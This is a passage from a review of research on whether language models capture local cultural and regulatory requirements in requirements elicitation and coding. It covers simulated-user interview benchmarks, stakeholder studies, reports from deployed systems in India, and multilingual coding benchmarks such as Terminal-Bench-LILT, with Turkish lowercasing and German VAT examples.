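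The researchers also had Claude 3 Opus grade the stories on how specific they were, how clearly they gave a reason, whether they described a problem instead of a solution, and whether they were clear and consistent. It gave at least one unacceptable score to 63% of GPT-4's stories and 15% of the students', mostly because GPT-4 gave poor reasons. None of the criteria concerns whether a story is true of the users. For example, the story "As a patient, I want to confirm my visit so that the clinic expects me" would probably pass even if the patient's daughter handles all the calls.

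### An automated test of interviewing

The largest test, *REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), had newer models interview a simulated user who revealed details only when asked. It started from 101 detailed English descriptions of websites. Three doctoral students turned each description into a full specification, then removed details to produce a short request. The 632 removed details, about six per website, formed the reference lists. GPT models played the user and judged the questions, and the interviewer had up to 20 turns.

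The best of seven models, DeepSeek V3.2, uncovered 32% of the missing details. GPT-5.2 found 13% and Claude Opus 4.5 found 8%. The models asked about visual style so rarely that none uncovered more than about 1% of those details. Letting them reason before each question made their questions more efficient but didn't reliably help them uncover more details.

These scores depend heavily on the instructions. In the follow-up *From Chat to Interview*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a checklist of topics and a procedure for choosing the next one. A model had compiled the checklist from descriptions of similar websites. GPT-5.1's score rose from 13% to 69%. A prompt based on Shen and colleagues' list of interviewing mistakes reached 52% without a checklist. So the low scores show how models interview with little guidance, not the best they can do.

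The checklist and the test came from separate parts of the same collection of website descriptions, so the checklist covers what the people who wrote those descriptions usually thought to specify. It would help the clinic in Jakarta only if someone had included single names and family bookings.

ReqElicitGym can also penalise an interviewer for asking about local needs. If a question doesn't concern anything on the reference list, the simulated user has instructions to reply politely that it does not care. The question then lowers the interviewer's efficiency score, which Jin and colleagues calculate as

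efficiency = Σ hᵢ / log₂(i + 1), divided by the highest value this sum could have reached

Here hᵢ is 1 if question i uncovers a new detail on the list and 0 otherwise. Later questions count for less. Suppose the list for the clinic has three details, and the interviewer uncovers them with its first three questions. The sum is 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13, which is the maximum, so the score is 1. If the interviewer first asks whether relatives book for patients, which isn't on the list, and then uncovers the three details, the sum is 0 + 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.43 = 1.56, and the score falls to 0.73.

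Jin and colleagues suggest using scores like this one as rewards for training interviewers. Rewards based on reference lists that contain no local needs could teach models not to ask about them.

### Real stakeholders and their own needs

Two studies from 2026 involved people describing their own work or wishes. The first, *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues, 2026), used transcripts of 12 interviews conducted by employees of eSentire, a cybersecurity company, at the company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to list the requirements that staff had stated outright, and the researchers compared its answers with a list that one of them had written and company experts had checked.

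At the best of four temperature settings, the model achieved 100% recall and 73% precision. These percentages come from only 22 requirements, which implies that the model found all 16 on the reference list and made six errors. At the other settings, precision was between 41% and 64%, and a company without a reference list wouldn't know which setting to choose.

In about two-thirds of the errors, the model mistook a staff member's description of manual work for a request to automate it. In another, it took a remark ending in "right?" for a request. How directly people state a need can depend on culture, and Muzammel and colleagues' Bangladeshi interviewees complained about this kind of misunderstanding between people. A model that reads descriptions as requests might help a client who only hints at what they need, but it would also invent requirements for a client who was just describing their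 day. Transcripts from one company can't show how often either would happen elsewhere.

The researchers then gave the model a description of the company's tools as well and asked it for *latent requirements*, meaning useful software that the conversations suggested but nobody had requested. Two experts from the company judged 104 suggestions and thought that, on average, 75% would save time. Many of their objections were about what was possible at eSentire. In about 16% of their comments, they said the proposed tool couldn't do the job, and in 22% they said the idea depended on access to particular data or systems.

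One suggestion was to check the quality of calls by transcribing and analysing recordings. This might save time in any country, but in Germany, for example, a works council would normally have a say in monitoring staff this way. The experts' time ratings would not reflect that. Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a latent requirement doesn't yet consider law, ethics or whether stakeholders would accept the result.

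In the second study, *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues, 2026), 26 software students and professionals in Germany each wrote five user stories about a new programming environment. GPT-4o rewrote the stories, and the participants compared the rewrites with their originals. They typically rated the rewrites as clearer and closer to what they had meant. In 43% of cases, the rewrite added something that the participant had left out but considered important.

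The participants knew which version came from the model, which may have influenced them. They found factual or logical errors in 7 of the 130 rewrites, and nine comments mentioned lost meaning or a shift of focus. Of these designs, this one has the best chance of exposing a culturally wrong requirement, because people can reject a sentence that isn't true of them. But programming tools probably differ less between countries than clinics do, so there may have been few such requirements to find.

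The table shows who spoke for the users in each test that scored complete requirements.

| Test | Who took the client's part | Who decided what was right | Could a culturally wrong requirement lower the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hymel and Johnson | People with a software idea | The same people | Yes, if they noticed it |
| *Context-aware LLMs for healthcare requirements engineering* | Nobody | Human experts | Only if the experts' list covered the point |
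| Korn and colleagues | German-speaking students in a role | The researchers | Only if it displaced something on their list |
| Quattrocchi and colleagues | A copy of the interviewing model | Authors of an existing set of 53 stories | Only if it displaced something on the list |
| Jin and colleagues, ReqElicitGym | A GPT model | Three doctoral students | No, the test scores questions about listed details |
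| Sivakumar and colleagues, stated requirements | Staff of one company | A researcher, checked by company experts | Yes, if nobody had asked for it |
| Mircea and colleagues | Software students and professionals in Germany | The same people | Yes |

### What simulated stakeholders can and cannot show

Simulated users are inexpensive, and every interviewer can question the same one. They are useful for checking whether a model asks about something researchers already know matters. For example, someone who knows the clinic could add "my daughter books from her own phone" to the simulated patient's hidden list and see which models find out. The test couldn't reveal that families share phones, because whoever wrote the list had to know that already.

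Without such a list, a simulated patient has to invent its needs from its training. If the interviewer and the patient are copies of the same model, they are likely to have the same defaults. The interviewer doesn't ask who owns the phone because patients usually have their own, and the simulated patient has its own for the same reason, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the app suits anyone. However, using related models for both roles doesn't guarantee a high score. In ReqElicitGym, where a GPT model played the user, GPT-5.2 uncovered less than half as much as DeepSeek V3.2.

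Jin and colleagues checked their simulated user against people. They replayed 33 interviews, with 555 questions, and compared when the simulated user and the human revealed a requirement. Agreement was 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But 15 of the interviews were about a salon and 18 about a ski business, the same numbers as in Korn and colleagues' study, so the "real users" were probably that study's German-speaking students, who were also answering from a description.

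People with needs of their own may behave differently from simulated users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The task was customer service for an online shop, not elicitation, and all conversations were in English. GPT-4o always played the shop's agent, and replacing only the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

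For each group, the researchers measured the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the average gap was 13.0 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English. With about 40 people in each group, small differences between these gaps may be due to chance, and the agent's success rates did not differ significantly between countries. The difference between dialects within the United States was clearer. Across all ages, the agent succeeded in 51% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

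The simulated customers were also easier to deal with than people. They used polite phrases such as "please" in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They attributed the failure to the customer alone in 62% of the conversations with people, who misunderstood the task or did only part of it, and in 40% of those with simulated customers.

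An interviewer that does well with a cooperative user may learn much less from a receptionist who is busy or won't contradict the director. Researchers can instruct a simulated receptionist to defer to the director, but the test then measures how well the interviewer handles the researchers' own idea of deference.

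## Case studies and practitioners' reports with cultural content

Few of the general tests involved local requirements that a model could get right or wrong. One study from Saudi Arabia did, although its subject was ethics. In *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI based Systems*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) had a model draft ethics requirements for two systems under development. One is an app that translates Saudi Sign Language from video into text. The other detects fake product reviews in Arabic and recalculates the products' ratings without them.

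### Ethics requirements for two Saudi systems

The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, in two ways. In the simpler one, they gave the model a summary of the system in a single prompt and asked for at least five user stories about transparency, fairness and data. Each story needed *acceptance criteria*, the conditions the finished feature has to meet.

In the other version, four agents running on the same model had different roles:

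1. A requirements engineer drafts the user stories.
2. A quality inspector checks that each story is clear, covers a single need and is specific enough for someone to estimate the work. The engineer revises the draft in response.
3. An ethics advocate looks for ethical problems affecting any stakeholder, and the engineer revises again.
4. A documentation assistant prints the final version.

The critics could end the process by approving the draft. But such agents tend to keep finding small faults, so the program stopped the discussion after two rounds of criticism even if they had not approved it.

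For comparison, the researchers interviewed one person per system, a researcher who had one to three years' experience developing it. The interviews took about half an hour and followed 12 cards from ECCOLA, a card deck about AI ethics. The reference lists drawn from these interviews contained 13 requirements for the sign language app and 8 for the review detector.

| System | Method | Requirements written | Interview requirements covered | Recall | Relevant additions from this method alone |
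|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign language app | Single prompt | 24 | 8 of 13 | 61.5% | 1 |
| Sign language app | Four agents | 28 | 7 of 13 | 53.8% | 12 |
| Review detector | Single prompt | 21 | 6 of 8 | 75.0% | 4 |
| Review detector | Four agents | 25 | 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 4 |

For each system, the two methods' recall differs by only one requirement. Across both systems combined, each method covered 14 of 21 requirements, or 67%, but the paper's conclusion reports 81% for the agents and 75% for the single prompt. Those figures count every matching statement the model wrote, so an interview requirement that the agents restated three times counts three times.

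The agents' clearest advantage is the 12 additions for the sign language app, which include audits of how the app anonymises videos, a way for users to opt out, and a plan for handling security incidents. These are useful, but they would suit an app in any country. The agents also made requirements more exact, for example by naming encryption standards or setting a 72-hour limit for answering appeals, but these details aren't specific to Saudi Arabia either.

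Neither method produced the most local requirement for the review detector. The interviewee wanted the system to ignore any expression whose meaning differs between Arabic dialects. Both drafts required fairness across dialects, but neither had a rule for ambiguous expressions. A programmer could implement the interviewee's rule directly, but would have to work out what to build to meet the drafts' fairness requirement.

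### Women in niqabs

In one run of the single prompt, the model asked for training videos of women wearing hijabs and niqabs, although the summary it received didn't mention clothing. The requirement is sensible because sign languages use facial expressions as well as the hands, and a niqab covers the face except for the eyes. A system trained only on people with uncovered faces may therefore fail for some Saudi women. The model suggested at least 100 videos for hijabs and 50 for niqabs, but these numbers have no basis in the summary. The requirement also avoids stereotyping, because the app would have to work for women who cover their faces without assuming that any particular user does.

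When the researchers repeated the prompt with another *seed*, the number that determines the model's random choices, the requirement did not reliably reappear. It was also missing from the four-agent run they analysed, even though the ethics advocate had instructions to reject phrases such as "all genders" and demand a list of specific groups. So the model had the relevant knowledge but did not use it reliably. A team that ran the prompt once could not tell what another run might have added.

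The interviewee had already asked for high accuracy for people wearing niqabs, glasses, gloves or face masks, so the model did not add something the human had overlooked. The successful run shows only that a model can come up with such a requirement from a description that doesn't mention it.

How often it would do so is unknown. If the prompt ran twice and succeeded once, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The recall figures also come from one run per method and system. Newer models may do better, but two cases on Gemini 1.5 Flash can't show whether they do.

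The summaries also contained strong cultural cues, since one named Saudi Sign Language and the other Arabic, so the study doesn't show what a model does with a request like the clinic's, which names no place or language. The reference lists came from people who build the systems, so needs known only to deaf signers or online shoppers may be missing. Nobody built software from the drafts, so the study can't show how much harm a missing requirement would have done.

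### A proposal for health chatbots

Orugboh (2025), in *Natural Language Processing Pipeline for Co-Designing Culturally Aware Health Chatbots*, proposes a way to gather requirements from communities that health services reach poorly. Residents would describe their experiences in workshops. A language model would then pick out the cultural needs, write them up as user stories and turn those into measurable specifications for developers. Orugboh expects this to counteract the biases of general models, but reports no test of it with users and leaves building the full pipeline to future work.

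The methodology section restates two earlier studies. It cites *AI based Multiagent Approach for Requirements Elicitation and Analysis* (2024) for a comparison of language models. That study tested four models on four projects, including a tool for ranking CVs and a chatbot about building rules in the Finnish city of Tampere. None of the projects was a health chatbot.

Orugboh's numbers also differ from those in the cited study. Orugboh's table gives similarity scores of 82% to 93%, with GPT-4 Omni (GPT-4o) scoring highest, and response times under one second. The cited study reports scores of 0.36 to 0.72, with GPT-3.5 scoring higher than GPT-4o on all four projects, and response times of about 2 to 17 seconds. Orugboh also describes Llama 3 as efficient for "cultural keywords", which the cited study didn't measure. The table is therefore not evidence that the pipeline would work.

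*Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza and colleagues, 2025) describes the workshops that Orugboh cites. The researchers held eight of them in May and June 2024, with 108 Latin Americans in Peru, Argentina and the United Kingdom. Participants made up stories about health conversations shown in simple drawings, so they could use their own experience without revealing it. Later they tried a chatbot that played characters from their stories.

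Much of what the participants said concerned families. One participant in Lima said that staff ask older people who arrive alone, "Don't you have children?" The researchers listed "patient and family as a functional unit" under the theme of the family network. At a clinic in Lima, relatives may need to book visits and see the reason for them, and these findings are better evidence of that than a national score.

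But health professionals also said that patients sometimes hold back the truth because they don't want relatives to find out. The booking app would therefore need to let a daughter help her father and also let him hide a visit from her. A model that had learned only that Latin American families are close might include the family account but leave out the privacy setting.

Other requests concerned access and the limits of a chatbot's role. A participant in the Peruvian city of Huancayo suggested WhatsApp because it needs little bandwidth, and a professor in Córdoba, Argentina, didn't want a chatbot to diagnose or prescribe. The researchers themselves drew these findings from the transcripts, so the workshops don't show whether a model could have drawn them.

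De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) came closer to testing that step in *Beyond Value Elicitation*. They had GPT-4o write moral profiles of individual participants from role-playing sessions, then checked the profiles against the participants' answers to new dilemmas.

### What developers of deployed systems report

Developers of systems already in use can say which local requirements they discovered late. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews in June and July 2025 with 10 AI developers and 7 experts in health, education, farming or law. The interviewees worked on eight systems used in India, Bangladesh, Colombia and four African countries. In most of these systems, users receive text that a model has written or translated. The interviews therefore cover requirements for AI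 products and the models' answers, not code written by models.

The clearest example of a default comes from Shiksha Copilot, which helps Indian teachers plan lessons. When a lesson needed examples of vitamins and minerals in dishes that pupils eat at home, the model often suggested Caesar salad. The developers changed the prompt to ask for Indian examples, but India was too broad a category. Education experts divided the state of Karnataka into north, south and coast, and the system now offers several regional examples for teachers to choose from.

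Separate evidence suggests that a country is too coarse a unit. *Common to Whom?* (2026) asked people from five regions of India questions about everyday cultural knowledge, and all five regions agreed on only 39.4% of them.

Some local requirements were administrative rather than matters of taste or values. Teachers submit lesson plans to supervisors in a format set by the state government, a requirement that anyone who knew the job could have stated in one sentence. Telangana's format differs from Karnataka's, and an education expert told Varuvel Dennison and colleagues that teachers would not consider a plan in the wrong format, however good its content.

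Official rules also differ between states and change over time. In Andhra Pradesh, FarmerChat, which advises farmers, uses only the state government's documents because the government there promotes natural farming and does not want to encourage the use of chemicals. ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers, could not answer questions about Rajasthan's new payments for families with a baby girl until experts noticed the gap in its records and added the policy. A model trained on every existing Indian rule would also have lacked a policy introduced after its training.

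Sometimes the users had to adapt instead. Farmers in Tamil Nadu used several dialect words for "fever" that VetBot, a chatbot about animal health, did not recognise. The developers added the words to the prompt, but as more cases came in they gave up and asked farmers to use standard Tamil. FarmerChat's developers, who had more resources, built a glossary that converts words from Bhojpuri, a language of northern India, into Hindi, which the models handle better.

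Small-business workers in Kenya and Nigeria described similar adjustments in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of general AI use in the workplace. They complained that AI tools made Americanised assumptions and mishandled local names. Some avoided mixing languages or switched to English. *Alignment Debt* (2025), which measures this kind of extra work in the same two countries, notes that few studies have traced it.

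Developers can report only the problems they noticed. The teams in Varuvel Dennison and colleagues' study checked whether answers were accurate and safe, but lacked the time and money to check for biases about culture, caste or identity. If a chatbot treated a patient differently because of a surname that signals caste, that would probably not appear in these interviews.

The study also did not compare results before and after a fix. The developer who described the Caesar salad guessed, reasonably, that unfamiliar food "might" reduce learning. Two of the four authors had helped build three of the systems, though they did not take part in the interviews.

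### A practitioner survey with nothing on culture

A broader survey of requirements practitioners, reported in *Opportunities and Limitations of GenAI in RE* (Hess, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2026), adds very little. About 130 people started the questionnaire between November 2024 and March 2025, and 57 finished it. Of those who gave a location, 116 were in Europe, 9 in Asia and 2 in Africa.

The survey reports no finding about culture. The paper cites Alsanoosy and colleagues' review of cultural influences, but only to support a general statement that requirements work is important.

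Some survey answers may relate to cultural differences. People who had used AI for elicitation complained of invented content and "overly simplistic" results. A draft that leaves out local needs could well seem too simple, but the survey didn't record what was missing. Respondents considered AI useful and fairly harmless for preparing interviews and workshops. They saw more potential for harm in using it to weigh competing needs or bring stakeholders to agreement, which are also the tasks where a director's authority could outweigh a receptionist's needs.

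Practitioners may still have cultural problems with AI despite the lack of findings. Many of the European respondents may work with names, calendars and office habits that the models already handle well. Hess and colleagues suggest that researchers could explore regional differences with larger samples.

### When a community overturns the first design

In some projects the first idea for the product was wrong. *REConnect* (Damian, Ghimire and colleagues, 2025) looks back on 26 projects in which University of Victoria students built software with communities in Canada and Nepal, and describes three in detail. None of the teams in those three used AI for requirements work, so the projects show what a model would have had to find out.

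A hospital in Rukum, a remote district of Nepal, was short of blood. The students planned an app where donors would register themselves. During their stay they learned that some people believed giving blood weakens the body or shortens life, and that many had little experience with digital tools. The final system sends the hospital's requests to ward leaders, local politicians who contact donors personally.

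Another student team in the Canadian city of Victoria planned a mobile app to help women fleeing violence find a shelter. Most of the women had no mobile phone, and any digital trace could have helped an abuser find them. The students instead built a website for shelter staff that uses pseudonyms for the women. Poverty and danger explain this change better than culture does, but as at the clinic, the design depended on who had a phone and who else might see it.

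The third project was a language app for a school in Tuktoyaktuk, an Inuit community of about 950 people in the Canadian Arctic. Only about four of its 100 or so families still speak the local language, Inuvialuktun, fluently. Elders, teachers and pupils helped design the app in workshops, which revealed a conflict between teaching the language quickly and teaching the correct pronunciation. The community settled it by having language teachers check everything in the app. A language model might have suggested the same feature, but only the community could decide how much speed to give up.

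Damian and colleagues argue that automated elicitation risks missing such needs because people reveal them only to someone they trust. This is plausible for the fears about blood donation but less convincing for the missing phones, since a short checklist could have included the question. However, a health professional in Peters and colleagues' workshops said that patients tell the truth more readily to computers than to doctors.

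The projects leave the question open because the researchers did not give the original briefs to a model to see what it would ask. They also coordinated the projects themselves and had no comparison group of projects without long visits.

*Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), a study from Bangladesh, compared responses from real people with those of models playing personas that differed by religion, gender and political affiliation. The real people's responses scored higher in every category. The study did not involve software requirements, but it gives a team little reason to trust simulated villagers or blood donors over real ones, even though simulating them would be cheaper than visiting them.

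## Coding tests built on local conventions

Coding benchmarks run the code that a model writes, so they can show whether a missed local convention leads to a faulty program, which studies of drafted requirements can't. But many benchmarks are in English, and those in other languages are often translations of English tasks. A task translated into Hindi tests whether a model can read Hindi, but not whether it knows that Indian software should display 1,234,567 as 12,34,567.

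*Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026) tests knowledge of such conventions with 300 coding tasks, 30 in each of ten languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Serbian, Spanish and Turkish. The researchers work for LILT, a company that designs AI evaluations and training environments in more than 200 languages.

### How the tasks test local knowledge

The benchmark follows the format of Terminal-Bench, a general set of tasks in which a coding agent works by typing commands. The agent receives an instruction and some files and writes a program. Tests that the agent can't see then run the program, partly on new data, and an attempt succeeds only if the program passes every test.

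Programmers wrote the tasks in their native languages, starting from problems they had met themselves. Each task has to be difficult because of the locale rather than the engineering, and the instruction leaves the local knowledge unstated. In one Japanese task, the agent has to fit log messages onto a screen 40 columns wide. Python's `len()` function counts 東京 (Tokyo) as two characters, although it takes up four columns. It also counts invisible marks that select a particular form of a character, often in a name. The instruction doesn't specify how to handle these marks, but the tests check that the program ignores them when it measures a line.

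Kim and colleagues let a task author leave a convention out of the instruction only if it is widely known among ordinary adults or programmers in the country. If a task involves law or medicine, the instruction has to cite or attach the source. An author may also give some rules from a closed set and test the rest. For example, one task gives a few rules of Czech typography and tells the agent to apply the full set. Under these rules, a line can't end with a one-letter preposition such as "k", and a number must stay on the same line as its unit.

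Every task goes through automatic checks, a review by an AI model and two reviews by people. This process rejected about a quarter of the tasks. An AI agent drafted about 10% of the tasks in the final set, using ideas that people had approved.

### Turkish usernames

In one of the hard tasks, the agent has to find duplicate registrations in a Turkish customer database. Turkish has both a dotted and a dotless i. Unicode's *tr_Lower.txt*, a file of rules for converting text to lower case, pairs I with ı and İ with i. Python's ordinary lowercasing functions pair I with i, as in English.

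Suppose a patient named Işık registers at a clinic in Istanbul as "ışık" and later types the name with caps lock on. The booking app converts both versions to lower case before comparing them:

```python
"ışık".lower()   # gives 'ışık'
"IŞIK".lower()   # gives 'işik'
```

The results differ, so the app accepts "IŞIK" as a new username, and one patient has two accounts. The name İpek causes a different problem because Python converts "İPEK" to five characters instead of four, turning İ into an ordinary "i" followed by a separate dot. The result can look the same as "ipek" on the screen, which makes the mistake hard to find.

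Programmers often use another Python function, `casefold()`, to compare text regardless of capitals. A user of Python's bug tracker, fbacher (2022), tried it on the Turkish letters and found that it had the same shortcoming. A correct solution has to exchange the letters first:

```python
import unicodedata

def username_key(name):
    name = unicodedata.normalize("NFC", name)
    name = name.replace("I", "ı").replace("İ", "i")
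    return name.casefold()
```

The `normalize` line is needed because a computer can store İ either as one character or as an I plus a dot. With this function, "IŞIK" and "ışık" give the same result, and so do "İPEK" and "ipek".

A function that lowercases names by the Turkish rule, which turns "I" into "ı", would be a mistake in Chicago, because "IAN" would become "ıan" and fail to match "ian". A model therefore has to implement the Turkish rule correctly and use it only where it applies. An Istanbul clinic with many foreign patients, whose names may not follow that rule, might do better to identify people by a patient number.

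### German VAT

One of the German tasks concerns value added tax (VAT), which has a standard rate of 19% and a reduced rate of 7% for certain goods. In a published answer to the Bundestag, the German government describes the list of reduced-rate sales as exhaustive, so anything not on it gets the standard rate. The agent receives a wholesaler's product names and a faulty program by a working student, and must write a corrected version that assigns the right rate under the law as of 1 January 2026.

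Many of the names are compound nouns. The last part of a German compound usually says what the thing is, so a *Brotmesser* (bread knife) is a knife, and the tax office treats it as one. Here are two simple ways to write the program:

```python
REDUCED = ("brot", "milch")   # bread, milk

def word_anywhere(product):
    return 7 if any(w in product.lower() for w in REDUCED) else 19

def word_at_end(product):
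    return 7 if product.lower().endswith(REDUCED) else 19
```

| Product | Meaning | Correct rate | `word_anywhere` | `word_at_end` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roggenbrot | rye bread | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Brotmesser | bread knife | 19% | 7% (wrong) | 19% |
| Milchkanne | milk jug | 19% | 7% (wrong) | 19% |
| Sonnenmilch | sun lotion, literally "sun milk" | 19% | 7% (wrong) | 7% (wrong) |

The second function follows the grammar and corrects two of the errors. It still fails on sun lotion, which any German shopper would recognise as a cosmetic. A good solution needs the rule about compounds and some knowledge of what the words mean.

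The task also requires knowledge of tax law. Most Germans can split the compound *Apfelsaft* (apple juice) into its parts, but fewer know that the juice is taxed at 19% and the apples at 7%. A failure alone therefore doesn't show whether the model misread a compound or misremembered the tax list. The difference matters because a company can give the model the list but is unlikely to think to explain how German nouns work.

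### What the models passed

Kim and colleagues gave six models five attempts at each task, using the same simple agent program for all six, and repeated any attempt that failed for technical reasons, such as a crash. GPT-5.5 passed 63.1% of attempts, Gemini 3.5 Flash 61.2%, Claude Opus 4.8 60.2%, Claude Opus 4.7 56.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 55.9%. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released about a month before GPT-5.5, passed only 31.2%, so a weakness of this kind can shrink a lot from one version to the next. Kim and colleagues don't explain the jump.

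The table shows the pass rates of the best three models by type of task, in per cent.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text conversion, such as changing scripts | 76 | 71.3 | 69.7 | 65.0 |
| Interaction with the environment, such as old file encodings | 25 | 70.4 | 69.6 | 64.8 |
| Internationalization, such as plurals and date formats | 52 | 63.5 | 60.4 | 60.8 |
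| Cultural and other, such as calendars | 129 | 58.0 | 55.7 | 57.2 |
| Text handling, such as search and usernames | 18 | 53.3 | 55.6 | 53.3 |

Kim and colleagues suggest that models do better at text conversion because standard libraries already handle much of the conversion. For text handling, these libraries often get local rules wrong, as Python's does with Turkish, so the model has to implement the rule itself. This explanation is plausible, but text handling has only 18 tasks. Always failing one of them lowers a model's score there by 5.6 points, which is more than the gap between the text handling and cultural categories for any of the three models.

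The cultural category is also broader than its name. It includes sorting Serbian words so that "dž", "lj" and "nj" count as single letters, counting the 42 letters of the Czech alphabet, and checking how a Czech apartment building divides its heating costs. Each of these tasks has one correct answer that a program can check. The question of whether a daughter may see her father's test results has no such answer, so the benchmark mostly covers formats and official rules and includes little about social practice.

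The best three models scored lowest in Hindi (51–53%) and German (50–57%), though Claude Opus 4.8 did equally badly in Japanese. The highest score was GPT-5.5's 74.0% in Spanish. German isn't rare in training data, so its low scores may simply mean that the German tasks were harder.

Another LILT project supports this explanation. For a public contest, LILT (2026) invited people to write coding tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail. The model passed every attempt at the three Hindi tasks and 22% of attempts at the 25 Chinese tasks. In Terminal-Bench-LILT, by contrast, all three leading models did better in Chinese than in Hindi. LILT says the contest figures reflect the submitted tasks, not the difficulty of the languages.

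### Understanding a language and knowing its conventions

Each task also has an English translation of its instruction. Kim and colleagues ran all the German, Hindi and Chinese tasks with the English instruction, keeping the files and tests the same. The table shows the resulting change in pass rate, in percentage points.

| Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
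| German | +0.7 | −3.3 | +4.0 |
| Hindi | +1.3 | +6.7 | −5.3 |
| Chinese | −0.7 | −4.0 | −6.7 |

No change reached 7 points, and the models scored 0.8 points lower on average in English. So their failures, such as calling `lower()` on Turkish text, probably didn't come from misunderstanding the instructions.

In these tasks, an English instruction still comes with German product names or Hindi text, so the model can tell which conventions apply. A one-line request from a clinic in Jakarta comes with no such files, so its language may be the only cultural cue. The result therefore doesn't show that the clinic could write its request in English without any disadvantage.

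The benchmark also can't show whether a model hasn't learned a rule or has learned it but doesn't apply it. Repeating the task with the rule stated in the instruction would help distinguish these cases. Twist and colleagues found a similar gap between what models have learned and what they use with programming languages.

### Benchmarks that translate the prompt

Other researchers have changed only the language that describes the problem. Kim and colleagues cite two such studies. In one, researchers translated real software repair tasks into ten languages, and performance fell by an average of 1.3% compared with English. In the other, pass rates on short problems fell by at least 13% in Chinese.

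In *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (2026), Afrin, Midolo and colleagues translated 460 Python and Java tasks from real projects into Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian. Native speakers on the team corrected every translation. The researchers then ran each version ten times on GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all models from 2024.

On the Python tasks, all three models did better with Chinese prompts than with English ones. GPT-4o mini, for example, passed 30.0% in Chinese and 23.4% in English. The advantage disappeared in Java and in a second set of larger Python tasks. The worst result was Claude's in Java, where it passed 37.1% in English and 17.9% in Hindi. Only 34% of its code from Hindi prompts compiled into a program that could run, compared with 49% from English prompts.

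Sometimes the prompt's language changed how a model interpreted the task. In one example, the model had to write a program to check a folder of files. With an English prompt, the program checked that the right files and folders existed, while with a Chinese prompt, it skipped the folders and checked that one file had valid contents. This changes the software's design but has no obvious connection to the needs of Chinese- or English-speaking users.

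Afrin and colleagues had native speakers examine the comments and *string literals* (fixed text that a program may display, such as an error message) in the models' code. The models often wrote these in English or mixed English with the language of the prompt. This is the finding most relevant to users, since a clinic that asks for its app in Spanish could get some of its messages in English. The correctness tests came from the English benchmark and were not meant to detect this. Part of the cause may be that each prompt included a function name in English, which the researchers had to keep so that the tests would run.

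Differences between languages can also come from the choice of problems. Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts*, gave seven models 1,144 problems in English, Japanese and Chinese. Across the problem sets, the gap between the best and worst languages ranged from 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points for closed models and from 3.6 to 6.6 for open ones. The best language was often one in which the source officially publishes the problems. Models may have seen the original wording in training, or the translations may have lost something.

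Translating the prompts into a stronger language improved results on two of the three sets. On the third, from the contest site AtCoder, translation into English raised the open models' accuracy by a median of 3.2 points and lowered the closed models' by 5.3. AtCoder problems are longer and more often tell a story (74% of them do by Tokumasu and colleagues' criteria, compared with 21% on the contest site LeetCode), so there is more to mistranslate.

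Language may matter more outside this group of widely used languages. For *BABELARENA*, Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026) translated 699 agent tasks into 23 languages, including Khmer, Lao and Tamil. Most of the tasks involve services such as booking and shopping, not writing software. All five models succeeded less often in the languages with the least training data. On one set of tasks, the models also had to process 1.7 to 2.1 times as much input in these languages as in English, which makes the same work more expensive. But the translations into these languages were also somewhat worse. They scored 3.9 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for major languages, and a model did the scoring for the smaller languages.

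Poor translation can greatly lower a model's test scores. According to LILT's *Multilingual Evaluation Surface*, a page of benchmark results, models scored an average of 20.7 points higher on a set of research tasks after people corrected the machine translations and adapted them to the local culture. LILT attributes the whole difference to measurement error, although adapting a task may also make it easier. LILT sells this kind of correction and adaptation, so it benefits if readers believe machine translation is inadequate.

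None of these studies tests whether the finished program suits its users. A model that scores equally well on translated problems in English and Turkish may still write a program that creates two accounts for a user named Işık.

### Reasoning and the hard tasks

Kim and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering would help. They took 19 hard tasks from their own benchmark and 19 from the general, English-only Terminal-Bench, and ran the best three models on them with reasoning on and off. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so they used its lowest setting instead. They effectively removed the time limit.

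Only GPT-5.5 improved significantly with reasoning. With reasoning on, the three models passed between 60.0% and 65.3% of attempts at the English tasks and between 10.5% and 35.8% of attempts at the others. They still passed none of their attempts at some German and Hindi tasks. Kim and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings the models to a similar level in English but leaves large differences in multilingual ability.

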